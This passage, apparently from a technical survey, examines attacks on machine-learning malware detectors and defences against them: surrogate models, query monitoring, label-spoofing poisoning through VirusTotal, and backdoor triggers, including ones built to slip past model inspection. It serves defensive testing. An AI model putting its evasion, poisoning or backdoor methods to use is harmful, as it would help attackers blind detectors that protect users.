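| C | 77.1% | 47.7% | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| D | 82.5% | 76.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Product B's surrogate had the highest agreement of the four, and B was the hardest to evade offline. A surrogate of product A with 79% agreement was almost as useful to the attacker as the one with 97%. The product caught 57.5% of the files made with the first and 56.2% of those made with the second. The published classifiers, which were not trained on any of the products' answers, also worked about as well as the surrogates. Surrogates with higher agreement did tend to produce more evasive files when the targets were the published classifiers.

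Rigaki and Garcia still favour surrogates, because published models will become outdated and a surrogate can keep up with changes in the target. They also note that neither attack used a surrogate's main advantage, which is that the attacker can look inside it and calculate gradients. Their results may therefore understate how much a surrogate can help.

Developers can run the same kind of test on their own detectors. The most useful comparison is between a surrogate trained on, say, 4,000 of the detector's outputs and one trained only on public data. The test measures how often each surrogate agrees with the detector on borderline files, and what share of the malware altered using each surrogate evades the detector. If the surrogate trained only on public data does as well as the other, restricting queries won't help much against this attack.

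### The boundaries of real antivirus products

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examined 11 antivirus products and found that most static detections depended on a few very small parts of the file. A surrogate can learn to give the right verdict without learning which parts those are, because malware usually has many other features that distinguish it from benign software.

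Surrogates trained only on the products' verdicts agreed with the products on about 94.5% of files. The products' accuracy averaged 91.5%, so these surrogates had learned some of the products' errors. But when Yang and colleagues made common changes to malware, such as adding benign content, these surrogates stopped flagging roughly 40% of it. That test didn't compare each verdict with the real product's, so it doesn't directly measure agreement near the decision boundary. However, the real products still flagged most of the files that two general-purpose attacks had altered in similar ways, which suggests that the surrogates relied on the wrong evidence.

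Yang and colleagues then trained surrogates to predict the decisive parts of a file as well as the verdict. Agreement rose to 97.4%, and the predictions covered 85% of the points the team had identified as decisive. Malware altered with this knowledge evaded the products several times as often as malware altered by the general-purpose attacks. Attackers could also use the knowledge to make most of the products flag harmless programs.

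Agreement improved by about three percentage points, so a tester who tracked only agreement would have judged the two surrogates similar and missed how much more the attacker had learned.

For seven of the products, average agreement fell from 97.5% to 95.9% over seven months of updates. Yang and colleagues used the same test files each time, so this shows that the products' verdicts on old files were stable, but not that a surrogate would still be accurate on malware that appeared in the meantime. The study also covers only static scans of files up to one megabyte.

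### Fewer queries and coarser answers

The simplest defence is to limit how many files each user may submit, but this hinders copying the detector much more than searching for one evasive file. If a service accepts 100 files a day from each account, an attacker with one account who needs 4,000 answers to train a surrogate would take 40 days, and updates might change the detector in that time. A search that needs 20 submissions would still finish within a day.

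Attackers can get around submission limits. With 40 accounts, an attacker can submit 4,000 files in a single day. Ali and Eshete assume that their attacker can spread queries over a longer period or across several internet addresses.

Slower answers have a similar effect but a possible drawback. Rigaki and Garcia found that attacking the antivirus products directly produced more evasive files than using surrogates, but was so slow that they stopped one run after 24 hours. They warn that deliberate delays could make surrogates more attractive, because an attacker can test thousands of files on a surrogate without waiting.

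A developer can also return less information, such as a label instead of a score. In their review of 44 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that every paper that compared the two got better copies from scores. Without scores, attackers need more queries, but legitimate analysts also know less about which alarms to check first. Antivirus products mostly withhold scores already. Rigaki and Garcia knew of none that gives users a score, and they trained their surrogates on labels alone.

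Some researchers have proposed watermarking, in which the owner trains the model to give unusual outputs for certain inputs, then queries a suspected copy with those inputs to see if it does the same. This may work against a competitor who sells a copy, but a malware author has no reason to let anyone else use one.

### Looking for suspicious sequences

An attacker who is searching for an evasive file usually submits many versions of the same program. A stateful defence keeps a record of submissions and looks for such patterns. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, designed one for malware detectors. It stores the 10,000 most recent submissions from all users together, so opening more accounts doesn't hide the pattern. For each new file, it calculates several indicators:

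- how few features differ between the file and the most similar earlier submission;
- how many features the file shares with an earlier submission, because malware has to keep the features it needs even if the attacker adds many others to make each version look different;
- whether the file has unusually many features, compared with the training data and with recent submissions;
- how unusual its combination of features is, according to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical inputs and does badly on atypical ones.

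The first indicator is

S = (d_avg − d_min) / d_avg,

where d_min is the number of features that differ from the most similar earlier submission, and d_avg is the average difference between files in the training data. If two files typically differ in 50 features and a new one differs from an earlier submission in only five, S is (50 − 5) / 50 = 0.9. If it differs in 45, S is 0.1.

A small model combines the indicators and decides whether an attack is under way. If so, MalProtect labels the file malicious, whatever the detector would have predicted. The attacker sees only another failure and may not realise that the service is monitoring submissions.

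Rashid and Such tested it with six detectors on two Android datasets and one Windows dataset. The attacker had the training data but not the model's parameters. The results are averages across the detectors:

| Dataset | Highest evasion rate without monitoring | With MalProtect | Submissions before it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 13% | about 6 |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 5% | about 6 |
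| Drebin (Android) | 91% | 6% | about 2 |

Three earlier monitoring methods, developed for other fields such as image recognition, did much worse, with average evasion rates between 19% and 71%. They look mainly at how similar the submissions are to one another. In MalProtect, the autoencoder's comparison with the training data influenced the decision most.

These are large reductions, but Rashid and Such edited feature lists instead of real programs. They also tried an adaptive attack on the Android datasets, in which the attacker knew about the monitoring and removed some features at each step to make the submissions look less alike. It did no better than the ordinary attack, which is encouraging, but a tester should also test against an attacker who calculates all the indicators privately and submits only files that look normal.

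The tests are weak evidence of how MalProtect would perform in ordinary use. In each test of false alarms, at least 10% of the submissions were adversarial and no more than 45% were benign. MalProtect's false positive rate then stayed close to that of the unprotected detector. Most real services receive a far smaller share of attacks, and Rashid and Such ran no test without any. Software developers who submit successive versions of a program seem especially likely to set off false alarms, since their files resemble each other, as an attacker's do.

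The length of the record is another limit. On a service that receives a million files a day, 10,000 submissions cover about 14 minutes. Someone who waited longer than that between submitting versions of a file would never have two in the record at once. MalProtect took as long as 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per file with 10,000 entries, and the time grows in proportion to the record. Storing a whole day would require a record 100 times as long, so each file could take 40 to 60 seconds. Faster hardware roughly halved the time in one test. A developer could also search the record more efficiently, but would have to show that detection didn't suffer.

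Pooling all users' submissions therefore helps much more against attackers who use many accounts at once than against patient ones. It is also designed to counter an attacker's search that starts from one file. An attacker who wants to train a surrogate model can submit thousands of unrelated programs, which look much more like ordinary traffic. Rashid and Such focus on the search and assume that rate limits will make copying the detector less practical.

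### Testing out of the developer's sight

Rate limits and monitoring cannot affect submissions that the developer never sees. Anyone can install an antivirus product on their own computer, disconnect it from the internet and scan as many files as they like. Yang and colleagues used installed products with no query limits. They averaged about 67 scans for each of some 120,000 malicious files, which comes to roughly eight million scans if the average applies to each product, more than any online service with sensible limits would have allowed.

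Criminals test their malware privately. On 27 May 2025, American authorities working with the Dutch and Finnish police seized four domains and a server. CyberScoop (2025) identifies one of the sites as AVCheck, a service for checking whether antivirus tools detect a file. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, cites the Dutch police as calling it one of the most widely used services of its kind. According to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*, AVCheck let customers test malware without raising alarms, unlike VirusTotal, which shares its results with antivirus companies.

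The seizure also covered crypting services, which disguise malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. A customer could disguise a file, check it against antivirus products, and try again if too many flagged it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025), investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the services were for, and email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups.

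The AVCheck case is good evidence that criminals will pay to test files before using them. It does not show that they train surrogate models, since AVCheck's customers only needed to find a file that passed. The authorities did not publish how often customers succeeded.

Checks that need a connection to the developer's servers make private testing less reliable. In Rigaki and Garcia's experiment, three of the four products detected more of the altered malware when they were online, and product D's detection rate on files altered with GAMMA rose from 76.6% to 99.9%. The malware was a few years old, so the online databases might help less with new files. An attacker can't tell from offline tests whether the online check will catch a file, but testing online risks giving the developer a sample.

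For a detector that anyone can install, a tester should set no query limit on the offline part. The tester can let the attacker search freely against a disconnected copy, then submit only the finished files to the connected product and count how many still pass. If the detector runs only on the developer's servers, a query limit is realistic, but it should allow for queries from all the accounts an attacker could plausibly open, over the whole time between updates.

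## Checking training data for false labels and planted samples

A file that an outsider submits to probe a detector can also end up in the training data for the next detector. Researchers demonstrated this kind of danger in 2006 on systems that learned signatures for internet worms (programs that spread by themselves) by comparing suspicious traffic with ordinary traffic. Roberto Perdisci and colleagues mixed fake worm traffic with real worm traffic, and one such system, Polygraph, learned useless signatures. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song showed that a worm's author could obstruct these systems even if every sample was correctly labeled, because the author decides what else the samples contain.

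Someone may have tried to poison malware detectors through VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the incident as a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and credits McAfee's threat researchers. They found a group of ransomware samples with the same compile time and discovered that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants didn't run but were still labelled as the original ransomware family. The entry classifies this as poisoning, but it reports no measured damage to any detector, and the uploader may only have been trying out the tool. The case still shows that a stranger can add many near-copies of a file, including broken ones, to a source developers use for training data.

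### What the attacker maximises

Poisoning involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The developer fits a model to the clean training data D and the planted files P together:

θ(P) = the parameters θ that minimise L(θ, D ∪ P).

Here L is the error on the training files. The attacker chooses P so that the resulting model is as useful as possible:

maximise G(θ(P)), with no more than n planted files.

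G is the attacker's gain, measured on files that the model classifies after training. It depends on the goal:

- For general degradation, G is the model's error rate on all files.
- For the protection of chosen malware, G is the share of that malware that the model labels benign.
- For the defamation of chosen benign software, G is the share of that software that the model labels malicious.

Each set P of planted files produces a different model, so measuring the gain exactly takes a full training run for every set. Testers therefore use rules of thumb to choose the files. If a poisoning test fails, a better choice of files might still have succeeded.

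An attacker usually has to plant many more files to lower a detector's overall accuracy than to make it mislabel one program. Suppose a detector labels each program by majority vote among the training files most like it. If 1,000 training files resemble a common type of malware and 900 of them are labelled malicious, the attacker must plant more than 800 similar files labelled benign to change the majority. An unusual benign program might have only three similar training files, all labelled benign, and four planted files labelled malicious would outvote them.

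The attacker also has to get the wrong labels into the training set. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of files that the developer has already collected. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam simulated a simple version of this in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023), flipping the labels of 10% and then 20% of randomly chosen training files for eight kinds of model. A real attacker would need write access to the developer's database. Label spoofing doesn't require this access, because the attacker alters a file so that antivirus engines mislabel it, then submits it like anyone else.

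### Harmless Android apps with malicious labels

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated label spoofing on Android. It lists 15 earlier poisoning studies on malware detectors. Ten tested attacks meant to help chosen malware evade detection, and five tested attacks meant to make the detector less accurate overall. None tested an attack meant to get a chosen benign app flagged as malware.

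One attack takes a harmless app and adds a small file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious. The app never uses the file, and the detectors' feature extractors ignore the part of the app that contains it. The engines therefore label the app as malware, while the detectors receive the features of a harmless app.

Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps rebuilt without the extra file, and no engine flagged any of them. This is good evidence that the added file caused the wrong labels. They then had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack by changing labels in their own training data.

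They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, and trained on 80%. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The poisoning rates refer to the whole training set, and MalScan is a feature extractor that analyses which functions in an app call each other:

| Features and model | No poisoning | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
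| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

In Lan and colleagues' experiments, 1% poisoning lowered detection by 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points, much less than the denial of service they describe, which would make the detector unusable. Every drop was smaller than the standard deviation across ten repetitions of the unpoisoned experiment. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than two points. With only 800 training apps, the losses were larger, at 5.1 to 20.4 points for a false positive rate of 0.1%, but results from such small sets also varied more.

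Heavier poisoning did serious damage, especially to the neural network. However, at a poisoning rate of 20%, two-fifths of the benign training apps were labeled malicious, which would be easy to notice.

Lan and colleagues also adjusted each detector's threshold so that it still caught 95% of malware. The linear model's false positive rate rose from 1.7% to 2.2% with 1% poisoning and to 12.0% with 20% poisoning. On a million benign files, even the smaller increase would add 5,000 false alarms.

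Defaming one app was far cheaper. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok and added slightly different copies of its feature list to the training data, all labelled malicious. Five copies make up 0.015% of the training set. The table shows how often the poisoned detector then flagged the real app. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, since each setting had ten runs:

| Features and model | 5 copies, 1% false positives | 5 copies, 0.1% false positives | 100 copies, 0.1% false positives |
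|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The planted copies raised TikTok's malware score enough to cross the lower threshold, but not always the higher one. With the higher threshold, the linear model never flagged the app, even after 1,000 copies. Setting the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% or less therefore gives some protection, though not with every model.

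This is strong evidence that a handful of files can be enough, but it comes from a single app, and the copies were edited feature lists rather than rebuilt apps. Attacking an app that closely resembles many others might take more planted copies, as in the invented example.

### Bi-Iocane and false labels in both directions

A developer can defend against the Android attack by extracting features from every part of an app that the engines scan. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes Bi-Iocane, an attack on Windows detectors that doesn't need the detector to ignore any part of the file. Antivirus engines often base a verdict on a few bytes, as *Breaking the Black Box* also found, while a learned detector usually combines evidence from much more of the file. Bi-Iocane can therefore reverse an engine's label with a very small change that leaves the detector's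 features almost the same.

Bi-Iocane can make antivirus engines label malware as benign or harmless software as malicious. The attacker knows nothing about the detector that will later train on the planted files. Unlike malware altered for evasion, these files don't have to work, since the developer only extracts features from them.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 13 antivirus engines. When it had to fool only one engine, it caused an average of 91% of malware to be labeled benign. It could also make ten of the 13 engines label benign files as malware, and did so for an average of 86% of benign files across those ten.

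The main test combined all 13 engines into one labelling service, which labelled a file malicious if any engine flagged it and benign otherwise. This rule makes it hard to pass malware off as benign but very easy to get harmless software labelled malicious, because one false alarm is enough. Most developers require several engines to agree before they label a file malicious.

They chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets, all of which had correct labels and correct verdicts from the unpoisoned detectors. For each target, they planted up to 100 files, consisting of one altered copy and slightly different variants of it. Then they retrained eight detectors, including ones based on EMBER's features, raw bytes and images made from programs. The success rates are averages over the eight detectors, measured on the original, unaltered targets:

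| Planted files per target | Malware labelled benign | Benign software labelled malicious | All 60 targets | Reported poisoning rate for all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% | 0.220% |
| 10 | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 0.404% |
| 25 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 0.955% |
| 50 | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 1.874% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% | 3.711% |

Yang and colleagues summarise the last row as 92.08% success with a poisoning rate of only 0.06% per target. The training set had about 168,700 files, so for one target the rate is

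100 / (168,700 + 100) = 0.06%.

But the detectors in that test had trained on the planted files for all 60 targets at once. That makes 6,000 files, or

6,000 / (168,700 + 6,000) = 3.4%.

The paper reports 3.711%, or about 6,500 files, and doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the detectors that reached 92.08% had trained on about 60 times as much planted data as the smaller figure suggests. Files planted for one target could also have helped or hindered the attack on another.

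A separate test is better evidence for the low rate. Yang and colleagues attacked one ransomware program and one benign program individually. Planting 100 files fooled all eight detectors about either program, while planting five fooled four detectors about the ransomware and six about the benign program. This shows that a rate of 0.06% can work, though on only two targets.

A developer who checked only the models' F1 scores on unaltered files would have missed the poisoning. The average score was 97.43% before poisoning, and no poisoning setting lowered it by more than 0.15 percentage points.

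The complete attack was a simulation, like the one on Android. Yang and colleagues put the planted files directly into the training set and assumed that the developer had collected them all. A real developer may take only a sample. If they keep one eligible file in 50, the attacker has to submit about 5,000 files to get 100 into the training set.

The labels would also be harder to reverse in practice. When Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered benign programs to VirusTotal, the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9, which many developers would accept as proof of malware. For 30 altered malicious programs, the average fell sharply, from 52.4 to 29.4, but nobody would label a file benign when 29 engines flag it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an attacker can use VirusTotal to get benign programs labeled as malware, but it doesn't show that an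 attacker can get malware labeled as benign. Yang and colleagues think that extending the method to more engines could make this possible, which is plausible given how little of each file the method changes, but they haven't shown it.

### Evasive malware that enters training as benign

Malware altered for an evasion attack can also poison the next detector's training data. If the altered file fools whatever assigns the labels, a developer who collects it will train the detector on it as an example of harmless software.

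*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, published in May 2026, measured this effect. The study used automatic tools to alter malware, added some of the altered files to the training data of an EMBER-style model, and tested the model on other altered files. It varied both the poisoning rate and the share of planted files falsely labeled benign.

On one of its two datasets, 26.1% of the altered test files evaded the original model. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the rate rose to 92.8%. The F1 score on unaltered files stayed at 0.996, so again the usual test did not reveal the problem.

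The danger to a well-built detector may be smaller than this result suggests. The original model had overfitted to a dataset with many similar files from only 17 malware families, and it detected only 28% of the malware in the researchers' other, more varied dataset. The researchers also had no dates for the files, so they could not ensure that training files were older than test files. They later found that some of the altered samples were faulty, but they expect this had little effect. On the more varied dataset, 72.9% of altered files evaded the model before any poisoning, which left less room for an increase.

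The planted files and the test files came from the same tools, so the model may have learned to treat traces of those tools as signs of harmless software. The traces would then work somewhat like a backdoor trigger, and the same poisoning would be less likely to help malware altered in another way evade detection.

When all the added files were correctly labeled as malicious, the model instead caught more of the altered malware than before, as in adversarial training. This also held on both datasets when 10% of the labels were wrong. With 20% wrong, the model caught less of the altered malware than before on the first dataset but still caught more on the more varied one. A developer who adds altered malware to make a detector more robust should therefore take the labels from the original malware rather than ask an antivirus engine to label the altered copies.

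### Auditing sources and labels

An audit should begin by checking where each file came from. Yang and colleagues recommend recording the source of every file, keeping public submissions separate from trusted collections, and treating antivirus verdicts as only one sign of the true label. They didn't test this advice, but it matters in their threat model because the attacker can reach the training data only through public submissions.

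The sources of training files also determine which attacks are possible. According to Lan and colleagues, researchers usually take benign Android apps from the official app store and malicious ones from VirusTotal. An attacker can still get harmless apps into the malicious half of such a training set, but getting malware into the benign half is much harder because the store vets apps before accepting them. The benign collection has to stay varied, however, or the model may learn to recognise where the files came from, as happened when benign files were taken from fresh Windows installations.

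Recording where samples came from may not expose planted content if honest people submitted it. Shapira, Berend and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, describe an attacker who hides a trigger in a contribution to a public code library. Unrelated developers then build the library into their own programs, which other people upload. The files would then come from many independent sources.

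The next check is how far the engines agree. The labelling rule can make a large difference, as the average VirusTotal counts from the two spoofing studies show:

| Submitted file | Engines that flagged it | Under EMBER's 2018 rule | Under EMBER2024's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Android app with an added file | 13 | left out | probably labelled malicious |
| Altered benign Windows program | 25.9 | left out | probably labelled malicious |
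| Altered Windows malware | 29.4 | left out | probably labelled malicious, correctly |

The 2018 rule's threshold of more than 40 engines would have kept out a typical file from either study, but it also discards real malware on which engines disagree, which is often the most useful to learn from. EMBER2024 requires agreement among five unrelated engines, but this doesn't guarantee five independent judgements, because companies with no business ties may all have a signature for the same well-known malicious file.

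A developer can send disputed files to a sandbox instead of discarding them. A spoofed app does nothing harmful when it runs, and a planted file that doesn't run at all is suspicious. The main difficulty is time. One machine would take about 240 days to run the 2.6 million files in EMBER2024's training set at the eight seconds per file that OBELISK's emulator needed, but less than two and a half days to run the most disputed 1%. Some real malware also hides its behaviour in a sandbox, so a run that shows nothing harmful doesn't prove that a label was wrong.

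### Near-copies and delayed labels

Both spoofing studies planted many slight variations of the same program. A developer who groups similar files and keeps one from each group would reduce 100 planted variants to one. EMBER2024 already excludes near-duplicates, and Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of similar files or their weight in training. Neither study measured how well its attack works after this step. Attackers could make the variants less alike, but variants that differ more from the target should also have less influence on how the detector classifies it. A useful test would measure how much this lowers the attack's success rate.

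Groups that contain both labels need special attention because, in a defamation attack, the genuine program is labelled benign while its near-copies are labelled malicious. Lan and colleagues suggest looking for this conflict. The altered copies also lose the original developer's digital signature. But real Android malware is often a modified copy of a popular app, so automatically deleting such copies would also remove real malware from the training data. It is better to have an analyst look at one file from each group. Simple metadata can help to find the groups, as it did in the VirusTotal case, where all the variants had the same compile time.

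Waiting before assigning a label gives antivirus companies time to correct their mistakes. EMBER2024's second scan, run after at least 30 days, shows that this can prevent false benign labels. Waiting may help less with defamation. The engines flag a spoofed app because it contains something they correctly recognise, so antivirus companies have no reason to change the verdict unless someone complains. Researchers have not yet measured how delayed labels affect either spoofing attack. Yang and colleagues list repeated scanning among the precautions that future studies should test.

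A delay means the detector is trained on new malware later. This may be acceptable if the detector's accuracy declines slowly, as the EMBER2024 model's did over its 12 test weeks. A developer can also use new malicious labels immediately and delay only the benign ones, but this leaves defamation unchecked and could make the malicious samples newer than the benign ones.

### Why filters miss the planted files

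Sanitisation means removing suspicious files from the training set before fitting the model. Lan and colleagues tested Deep k-NN, which removes a file if most of the k files most similar to it have a different label.

The check hardly affected the attack on TikTok. With 100 planted copies and thresholds set for 1% false positives, the attack still succeeded in at least nine out of ten runs on every detector. The planted copies are all close together and have the same false label, so each copy's label matches those of its neighbours.

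Lan and colleagues tested the filter only against 100 planted copies, although five had been enough to fool most detectors at that threshold. The filter may work better against smaller attacks. If an attacker plants five copies and the filter looks at 11 neighbours of each, at most four of those neighbours can be other planted copies. The remaining seven could outvote them if they have benign labels.

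Filtering also removed useful data. With no attack and a false positive rate of 0.1%, filtering with k = 3 reduced the share of malware caught from 66.8% to 18.5% with MalScan's features, and from 58.9% to 35.3% with MaMaDroid's. The losses were greater with k = 11. When 10% of the training data was poisoned to degrade the detector in general, filtering with k = 11 raised the neural network's detection rate by about 20 percentage points but lowered the boosted trees' rate by about the same amount.

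Yang and colleagues tried five other filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of the files in each class. Bi-Iocane succeeded on 92% of targets without a defence and on between 82% and 87% after filtering. Each filter removed over 4,300 files per class, enough to remove all of the roughly 3,000 planted there and stop the attack completely. But the filters removed the wrong files, because they select files with unusual features or unusual training errors, and the planted files look much like ordinary programs.

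### Limits on influence

Another approach limits the effect of planted files that go undetected. In deep partition aggregation, the developer divides the training files into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote of the models. Which part a file goes into depends only on the file itself, so one planted file can change only one model's vote.

With five parts and a unanimous vote, two planted files can at worst change the vote from 5–0 to 3–2, which leaves the verdict the same. Three could reverse it, so the guarantee covers at most two planted files.

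Yang and colleagues tested this defence with five parts, and Bi-Iocane still succeeded on 86% of targets. This is consistent with the guarantee, because they had planted 100 files per target, or about 20 in each part if the files spread evenly, so all five models had learned from poisoned data.

To guarantee a verdict against 100 planted files, the developer would need at least 201 parts and a unanimous vote. Each model would train on only about 840 files. In the Android results, Lan and colleagues' linear model caught 92.4% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when trained on about 33,000 apps, but 66.6% when trained on 800. A vote among 201 models would probably do better than one of them alone, but few of its verdicts might be unanimous.

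The guarantee would cover more poisoned files if the developer put all the files from one source, or all near-copies of one program, into the same part. A hundred variants of a program could then change only one vote, if the grouping method recognised them as variants. To change more votes, the attacker would have to use many sources or make the files less alike. Yang and colleagues didn't test this version, so anyone who adopts it should test attacks on the grouping method as well as on the model.

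A developer can also measure a source's influence directly by retraining without it and listing the verdicts that change. Each source requires a separate training run, so this is practical only for large sources or those already marked as doubtful in the audit.

Comparing the new model with the previous one takes less work. Both spoofing attacks target unaltered programs that an unpoisoned detector classifies correctly. If the developer keeps a fixed collection of important benign software and known malware, and runs both models on it before each release, the verdict on a defamed app or a protected piece of ransomware will differ between them. This works only if the collection includes the target, which is likely for TikTok but unlikely for a small company's accounting program.

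The comparison should list individual files, because averages can hide a targeted attack. Shapira and colleagues tested each malware family separately and report detecting up to 99.23% of poisoning attacks aimed at whole families. Their method did worse when the attacker wanted to protect only a single piece of malware, because the detector still caught the rest of its family.

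## Checking a trained detector for hidden triggers

Unlike label spoofing, a clean-label backdoor attack doesn't require antivirus engines to mislabel files. The attacker plants the trigger only in harmless programs, so the engines label every planted file correctly. A model trained on these files learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is harmless, and so passes malware that carries it.

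The toy detector from the earlier sections shows how this happens. Its malware scores 3.0, from a bias of −1.5 and suspicious features worth 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Suppose no ordinary file has feature T, so T has a weight of zero. The attacker adds T to benign programs that happen to have the first two suspicious features. These programs score −1.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.0, although they are labeled benign. Training could correct the error by lowering the weights of the suspicious features, but then the model would miss real malware. Lowering the weight of T corrects it without changing the score of any ordinary file. If that weight settles at −3.5, the planted programs score 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5, and malware with T scores 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 and passes.

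Ordinary test files don't contain T, so their scores stay the same and the accuracy test shows nothing unusual.

Planted programs with no suspicious features would have much less effect. They already score −1.5, so giving T a weight would improve the model's fit only slightly. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) conclude from similar reasoning that the planted files should look unlike typical benign software and that the trigger should use feature values that few other files have.

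### Two measures and a control

Let F be the detector trained without planted files, F_b the one trained with them, and x + t a malicious file x with the trigger added. Then

clean accuracy = (unaltered test files that F_b labels correctly) / (all unaltered test files)

backdoor success = (malware with F(x) = malicious and F_b(x + t) = benign) / (malware with F(x) = malicious).

A tester should also calculate the second rate with F in place of F_b, because a trigger can hide malware from a detector that nobody has poisoned. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests, a clean neural network caught only 19% of malware carrying a trigger made of 16 features typical of benign software. Most of the success of such a trigger is evasion that doesn't depend on poisoning. With a trigger made of rare values, the clean network still caught all the malware, while a network trained with 30 planted files caught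 almost none, a difference due entirely to the poisoning.

### Triggers chosen with model explanations

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, chose triggers using SHAP, a method that divides a model's score for a file into contributions from each feature. They built two kinds of trigger. For a conspicuous trigger, they combined influential features and gave each one a rare or otherwise weakly informative value. They chose these values separately, so the combination may not occur in any real program. For a blended trigger, they picked a feature value typical of benign software, kept only the benign files that had it, and repeated the search among those files, so the finished combination already exists in real benign programs.

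The attacks targeted EMBER's tree model and a neural network that uses the same features. With 6,000 planted files (1% of the 600,000-file training set) and a conspicuous trigger of eight features, the tree model detected less than 3% of triggered malware on average. With 1,500 planted files (0.25%), it detected less than half. Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

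In those tests the attacker could edit any feature. Most of EMBER's features come from hashing, which makes them very hard to set to a chosen value in a real program, and Severi and colleagues found only 17 that their tool could change independently. When they limited the trigger to these features and planted 6,000 files, the tree-based detector missed 44% of malware with a conspicuous trigger and 17% with a blended one, compared with more than 97% in the earlier tests.

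The trigger also broke some of the malware, and sandbox tests suggested that at most 47% of malicious files could take it and remain malicious. If staying malicious is independent of evading the detector, about 0.44 × 0.47 = 21% of files with the conspicuous trigger would do both. An attacker who writes malware to suit the trigger could achieve a higher rate.

Tian and colleagues needed far fewer files. Using 16 editable features, they planted 30 files, or 0.01% of the benign training files and 0.005% of the whole set. The neural network then caught only 0.018% of malware carrying the trigger. In a test with unrestricted editing, one planted file was enough. Most of the altered malware still worked, with 81 of 100 files behaving maliciously in the sandbox, compared with 89 before the change.

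However, the attack worked poorly against EMBER's decision trees, even with thousands of planted files. The trigger was also odd enough for a simple rule to catch, since it required thousands of web addresses and a compile date in 2049.

### A backdoor for one malware family

A malware author has no reason to protect anyone else's malware. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits that the author's own samples share. If T is the author's malware, R the remaining malware, B the benign software and m the trigger, the attacker looks for the m that solves

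minimise λ₁L(T + m, benign) + λ₂L(R + m, malicious) + λ₃L(B + m, benign) + λ₄|m|.

L is the model's error measured against the label shown, |m| is the number of features in the trigger, and the λs weight the terms. The second term is unusual because it penalises triggers that also protect other people's malware. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the poisoned model.

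The data came from 149,534 Android apps, with 67% used for training. The poisoning rate of 0.1% therefore means about 100 planted apps. The table shows how much malware passed as benign once it carried the trigger, for three of the ten families tested. The last two columns use only features that the attackers could add with code taken from real apps, and they include that code's side effects:

| Protected family | Family, any features | Other malware, any features | Family, real code | Other malware, real code |
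|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |

The F1 score on unaltered apps stayed within 0.003 of the clean model's 0.926. Knowing the malware family didn't help the developer much. Even when the training set included two-thirds of a family's samples, correctly labeled as malicious, at least 88% of the triggered samples still passed as benign.

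Yang and colleagues inserted the code with an extended version of the 2019 tool by Pierazzi and colleagues. Scano and colleagues had to repair the original tool before the apps it produced would run, so the claim that the triggered malware still works needs a new test.

Selective triggers are also harder to find by inspecting the model. One inspection method, MNTD, trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another model to tell the two groups apart. On the trigger that Severi and colleagues designed, it gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 92% of the time. For Jigsaw Puzzle, it did so only 52% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

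The comparison exaggerates the benefit of selectivity because the poisoning rates also differed. The first test used a rate of 4%, or 24,000 files on EMBER's full training set, while the Jigsaw Puzzle models had rates of 0.1% to 0.2%, or 100 to 200 apps on the full Android set. MNTD scored 96% against a non-selective backdoor on the same Android data, but with a hint about which features the trigger used. Tian and colleagues' non-selective trigger also escaped MNTD on Android (53%), though much less often on Windows (84%).

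### RAMP and benign files that look malicious

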